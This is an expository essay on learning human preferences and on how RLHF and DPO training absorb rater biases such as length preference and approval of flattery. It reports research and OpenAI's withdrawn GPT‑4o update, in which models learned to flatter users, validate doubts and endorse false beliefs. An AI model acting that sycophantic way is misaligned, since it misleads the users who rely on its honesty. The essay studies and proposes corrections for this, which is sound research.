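They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. At St George's, the school, its applicants and the public could have agreed that a foreign name must not count against anyone. A program that followed this rule would have treated applicants more fairly than one that matched the assessors' preferences. Nobody would have needed to find out whether the assessors' prejudice was a mistake or a sincere wish.

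The people who negotiate a standard can share a prejudice, just as a panel of assessors can. A negotiation open to applicants should make this less likely, because they can object, but it doesn't guarantee a fair result. A role also rarely settles every detail. A standard might require financial advisers to serve the client's interests, but an AI adviser would still have to work out what those interests are from what the client says and does. Preferences would therefore still be useful evidence, within limits set by the standard.

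### Inferring what people had in mind

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2024) argue that algorithms should still be used to learn what people want, but should not treat behaviour as a direct measure of it. Recommender systems predict clicks, while their designers hope to learn what users like, and people click without thinking. A program trained on a radiologist's diagnoses predicts what the radiologist would say on the spot, when a hospital would prefer the radiologist's considered judgement, and experts get tired. They argue that algorithms should instead infer the mental state behind the behaviour, using what psychologists know about how one leads to the other.

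Using psychological theories to identify mistakes would help where psychologists have good evidence. If tired radiologists miss more tumours, a program could give less weight to diagnoses from the end of a shift. This approach doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because a psychological theory that classes some wishes as errors includes a normative assumption.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to infer motives from long records of what people do on their computers. The system first writes factual notes about a person's actions. A language model then groups notes that conflict or form a pattern, proposes a motive for each group, and repeats the process on the proposed motives to reach more general ones. A note can belong to several groups. For example, a note about handling a lot of administrative work might suggest a tendency to take on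 too much if it is grouped with an offer to do extra jobs for the lab, but procrastination if it is grouped with a list of unfinished priorities.

Zhao and colleagues collected 174 ratings of the system's conclusions and those of an earlier method, on a scale from −3 to 3. The new system scored 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for the earlier method, but 1.30 for accuracy, against 1.72. They then recorded 12 people's computer use for at least four days and used the inferred motives to guide an AI agent. Across 35 tasks, the agent's actions met people's underlying needs significantly better than the alternative and were just as useful in the short term.

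In one of their examples, a student who says she wants to learn is so busy that she has a chatbot do her homework. The system infers that she loves learning but has too many commitments, so an agent using that inference reserves study time in her calendar. The record would also fit a student who cares more about her other commitments and says she wants to learn because it sounds good. The system may be right to give her stated wish priority over her behaviour, but the record doesn't establish that.

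The student might know which reading is correct, so asking her would be a sensible check. It is a weaker check on motives she had never noticed, which the system is also meant to find. People in the gambling experiments readily accepted general rules that their own choices contradicted, and they might accept a flattering account of their motives just as easily.

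## Language models trained on flawed human judgments

Companies that train language models collect large numbers of human judgments, usually by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. The record contains the choice but not the reason for it. A rater may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it flatters the person who asked, and training treats either preference as evidence that the answer is better.

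### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these choices train a reward model, a network that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score r. Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

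Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. These rates come from the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, which assumes that errors are random.

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this relationship to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption about raters.

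### Is length a quality or a bias?

Suppose raters favour long answers regardless of what the answers say. Let z be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let b be the strength of the bias. The formula becomes

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j + b(z_i − z_j)).

Adding any number c to the reward for length and subtracting c from b doesn't change the choices the formula predicts, because the difference in rewards gains c(z_i − z_j) and the bias term loses the same amount. More comparisons can't determine how to divide the effect of length between reward and bias, because every division fits them equally well.

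A realistic size for this effect comes from MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons by 227 annotators. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports that answers at least one and a half times as long as their rivals won about 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.99. The table rounds this to 1 and assumes that raters would show the same preference between otherwise identical answers. The language model initially gives long answers half the time, and λ is 0.5.

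| What the analyst declares | Value of length | b | Predicted wins for the long answer | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length is a real quality | 1 | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| Half quality, half bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Length has no value of its own | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Length wastes the reader's time | −1 | 2 | 73% | 12% |

The raters' choices are consistent with every row. Ordinary RLHF and DPO assume the first row because they have no bias term. They also exaggerate the preference for long answers, from 73% among raters to 88% in the model. If λ were 0.1, the model would give a long answer more than 99.99% of the time.

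An analyst who makes the normative assumption that length has no value of its own gets the third row. This is a small-scale example of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. The assumption may be wrong, since longer answers sometimes contain more and are better for it.

Ferrara and colleagues proved that, even when we know who made each choice and enough annotators judge the same pairs, the choices determine the differences between annotators' biases but not their average bias. Suppose three annotators' estimated biases toward long answers are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The same choices would fit biases of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 if length were worth 1 more. We can tell from the choices that the third annotator likes long answers more than the first, but not whether the second is biased at all.

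### Flattery learned from approval

By 2024, researchers had found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's stated views. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this preference makes a trained model more likely to endorse a false belief that the user has expressed, which they call sycophancy. If training strongly penalizes moving away from the starting model, sycophancy increases when answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

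A reward model can give correction a higher average reward than agreement even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few firm rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The average log-odds of agreement winning are then −0.11, so a reward model that fits these choices exactly will give correction the higher reward on average.

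Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions from datasets whose answer keys supplied the ground truth, and added mistakes with phrases such as "I think the answer is X". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for about 30 to 40% of questions. The researchers added the mistakes but did not create the reward models' preference for them.

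The researchers then had an ordinary language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward models gave agreement higher scores, and rarer on the others.

One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. The paper proposing this proves that it changes the trained model as little as possible, but doesn't test it. The penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. It also requires somebody to know which claims are false, which is possible for trivia but not when a user has decided to leave a spouse and wants encouragement.

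### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

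The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell from this episode what approval ratings do on their own.

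OpenAI's checks before release failed. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so users' taste for flattery could raise the model's scores in the trial as well as in training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

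OpenAI could call the behaviour a failure despite the good ratings because its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over such problems even when users' ratings were good.

### How much users reward flattery

Later measurements support OpenAI's explanation. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers.

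Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT‑5.4‑mini different instructions to make it more or less sycophantic, then tested its accuracy by repeatedly challenging its answers to factual questions. An "objective" version, told to judge claims on their merits, was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for one told to put agreement first.

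About 400 people then each used one version, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on their emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. It had no measurable effect on the quality of the finished emails, which another language model graded. Training on these ratings would therefore make a model less like the most accurate version. But the participants weren't answering factual questions, so they had little chance to notice its greater accuracy. They may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy, although it was instructed to be respectful.

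More flattery does not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain found that users rated the versions instructed to flatter no higher than the version given no instructions, which was already fairly sycophantic. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared answers ranging from critical to extremely flattering, and in most conditions ratings such as warmth fell once the flattery became heavy. Training on approval may therefore favour flattery that is mild enough that people don't object to it, which is also harder for testers to notice.

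### Declaring the bias in advance

Ferrara and colleagues' method, bias-adjusted DPO, adds the term b(z_i − z_j) to ordinary DPO. The developer names an attribute z that a program can detect in an answer, and training estimates annotators' bias b towards it while adjusting the language model. A comparison changes the model less if the bias helps to explain the result.

Suppose b is 1 and the model doesn't yet favour either of two answers that differ only in length. Ordinary DPO gives every comparison a weight of 0.5. Bias-adjusted DPO gives a win by the long answer a weight of 0.27 and a win by the short one a weight of 0.73. Since the long answer wins 73% of the time, the two effects cancel and the model keeps giving long answers as often as before.

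By default, the method keeps the attribute as common as it was in the starting model, but a developer can choose another target, such as half of all answers. The comparisons do not determine which target is right, and Ferrara and colleagues call the choice "a normative decision".

They first tested the method with planted biases. They signed existing answers with first names that suggest a woman or a man, and a white or a Black person, then simulated 60 annotators who favored some names. The table shows how often models of two sizes used each kind of name when the method estimated one shared bias for all the annotators.

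| Name and model size | Before training | After ordinary DPO | After bias-adjusted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, 0.5 billion parameters | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Black-coded name, 0.5 billion | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| Woman's name, 8 billion | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Black-coded name, 8 billion | 52% | 99% | 56% |

The method removed 81 to 95% of the shift. Estimating a separate bias for each annotator made almost no difference to the language model, which isn't given information about who made each choice. But those estimates closely matched the planted biases, so a company could use them to find its most biased annotators.

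These conditions favoured the method because the simulated annotators chose by the same formula that it fits. The starting model also already used each kind of name about equally often, so the setup guaranteed that keeping this balance was correct.

The researchers tested the adjustment on MultiPref, where real annotators had a natural preference for longer answers. Ordinary DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens (words or parts of words) longer, and the adjustment removed about half of the increase. Nobody knows the right length, so the researchers also checked whether the trained model predicted annotators' choices better when the answers differed in length, as a model that had absorbed the bias would. With the adjustment, this advantage fell from 13 percentage points to 2 or less. But they had trained the starting model on the answers most annotators preferred, so it may already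 have absorbed some of their preference for length.

Any attribute the developer doesn't declare stays in the model. Correcting one attribute can strengthen another. When the researchers applied an existing correction for length at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points rose from 58% to 70%. To use bias-adjusted DPO against flattery, a developer would need a program that reliably recognises flattery.

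### A small trusted sample

Many developers now use language models as judges because they are much cheaper than people. These judges have their own biases and tend to favour longer answers, whichever answer is presented first, and answers from models like themselves.

A small set of trusted judgments can correct a large set of biased ones. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer summary in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On a separate sample of 1,000 similar pairs, the judge also chooses the longer summary 70% of the time, while people choose it 55% of the time. Subtracting the difference of 15 points from the large set gives an estimate of what people would have chosen there. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this correction to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

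corrected loss = loss on the many AI labels − (loss on the AI's labels for the trusted sample − loss on the human labels for the same sample).

If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, the method also gives extra weight to trusted comparisons that resemble the large set.

Xia and colleagues planted a different bias in each of three tasks. By default, 20% of the labels were trusted, and the biased judge agreed with the trusted source 63% to 67% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a comparison text.

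| Task | Planted bias | Trusted and biased labels mixed | With correction | Trusted labels only, for all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing film reviews positively | Towards the first answer listed | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Towards longer summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Towards answers the judge would be likely to write | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction helped in every task but left much of the gap open. When a second AI model scored the results, the improvement in dialogue shrank to 1.6 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

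Models, rather than people, supplied the trusted labels in these experiments. Another sentiment model labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators in the other two tasks. In each task, the model that supplied the trusted labels also scored the results in the table. The experiments therefore show that a small sample can pull a model towards a chosen judge's preferences, as the method is meant to do, but they don't test whether that judge is right.

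If the trusted sample is very small, chance errors in it can do more harm than the bias it corrects. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore correct only part of the bias. In a simplified form that assumes unlimited AI labels, the best share to remove is

a = B²/(B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias in each training step, n is the number of trusted labels and S measures how noisy they are. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the method removes half of the bias with 100 trusted labels and 99% of it with 10,000. In practice, a program estimates the best correction during training.

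Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on a public collection of preferences, treating a small part of it as trusted human labels and randomly reversing some of the rest. With 1% trusted labels and 20% of the others reversed, their method predicted the recorded preferences 77% of the time, compared with 70% for a correction that aims to remove all of the bias and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. But random reversals are noise, so the experiment did not test the harder problem of learning from systematically biased judgments.

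They also used real reward models as judges, whose natural disagreements with the record were mostly about style, such as wordiness. With a judge that matched the record 82% of the time, their method reached 76%, compared with 66% for the trusted labels alone. With an untrained judge that matched it 50% of the time, the method still reached 71%. A judge that does no better than chance should provide no useful information, so something other than correcting bias must explain that gain, and it may have contributed to the others.

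In another experiment, the labels treated as human came from UltraFeedback, a dataset built from AI feedback. The last experiment had a more reliable standard because it used school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The model solved 72.1% of new problems when 5% of the training problems had checked answers, and 75.2% when 30% did.

Both papers define success as matching the trusted labels, so their proofs hold even when those labels are wrong. Suppose the flattering answer is never better than its rival, but an AI judge picks it 52% of the time and the trusted people pick it 65% of the time. The correction would treat the 13-point difference as the judge's bias against flattery and add it to the judge's rate. The model would then be more sycophantic than if it had learned from the AI judge alone.

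Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest correcting their own method by estimating the annotators' average bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. A company could find such people to judge spelling or arithmetic, but to find them for flattery, it would first have to decide how much reassurance a good answer should contain.

### Raters under strain

The corrections above treat a person's bias as fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit to test whether the same rater judges differently under strain, for example after a long session or after reading many accounts of abuse. They suspect that strained raters prefer answers that comfort the user immediately but put off practical advice.

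A modest effect could matter. Nobody has measured the real values, but suppose raters make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. If rested raters would choose it 50% of the time, raters overall would choose it 53% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model would then give the comforting answer a reward 0.12 higher than the alternative. If λ is 0.1, the answer's odds in the trained model rise by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3, so a model that gave comforting answers half the time before training would give them 77% of the time afterward.

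Hiring more raters wouldn't remove a shift in judgment they all share. Developers usually check a reward model against judgments they held back from training. If those judgments came from the same strained raters, a reward model that had learned the effects of strain would pass.

An auditor with a company's records could check whether raters' preferences drift during a session, or shift among many raters at once when the share of distressing material rises. The auditor would have to control for changes in topic, instructions and the model that wrote the answers. If preferences were still stable, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. The most direct test is to measure whether the preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to distressing material, but outsiders can't run it because they don't have the records.

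Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed a pilot for outsiders that measures models' answers instead. It would test three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 on 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral and the rest about trauma, loneliness or possible danger. Software would measure features such as how early an answer offers comfort and how much it offers before suggesting help. They have not reported results. A positive result would show that the software can detect differences in emotional style, but not that strained raters caused them. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than people who compare answers.

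Even the full audit would have no independent measure of a good answer. It would compare each rater's judgments under different conditions, which could show that strain changes those judgments but not that the rested ones are correct. Assuming they are correct seems reasonable for most questions, but it wouldn't help with flattery, which rested raters may like just as much.

GPT‑4o judged some of the comparisons used to train Tulu 3. If GPT‑4o had picked up an emotional style from its own raters, it could have passed that style on to Tulu 3, even though those raters never saw Tulu 3. The pilot might detect the style in Tulu 3, but it could not trace it back to GPT‑4o's raters.
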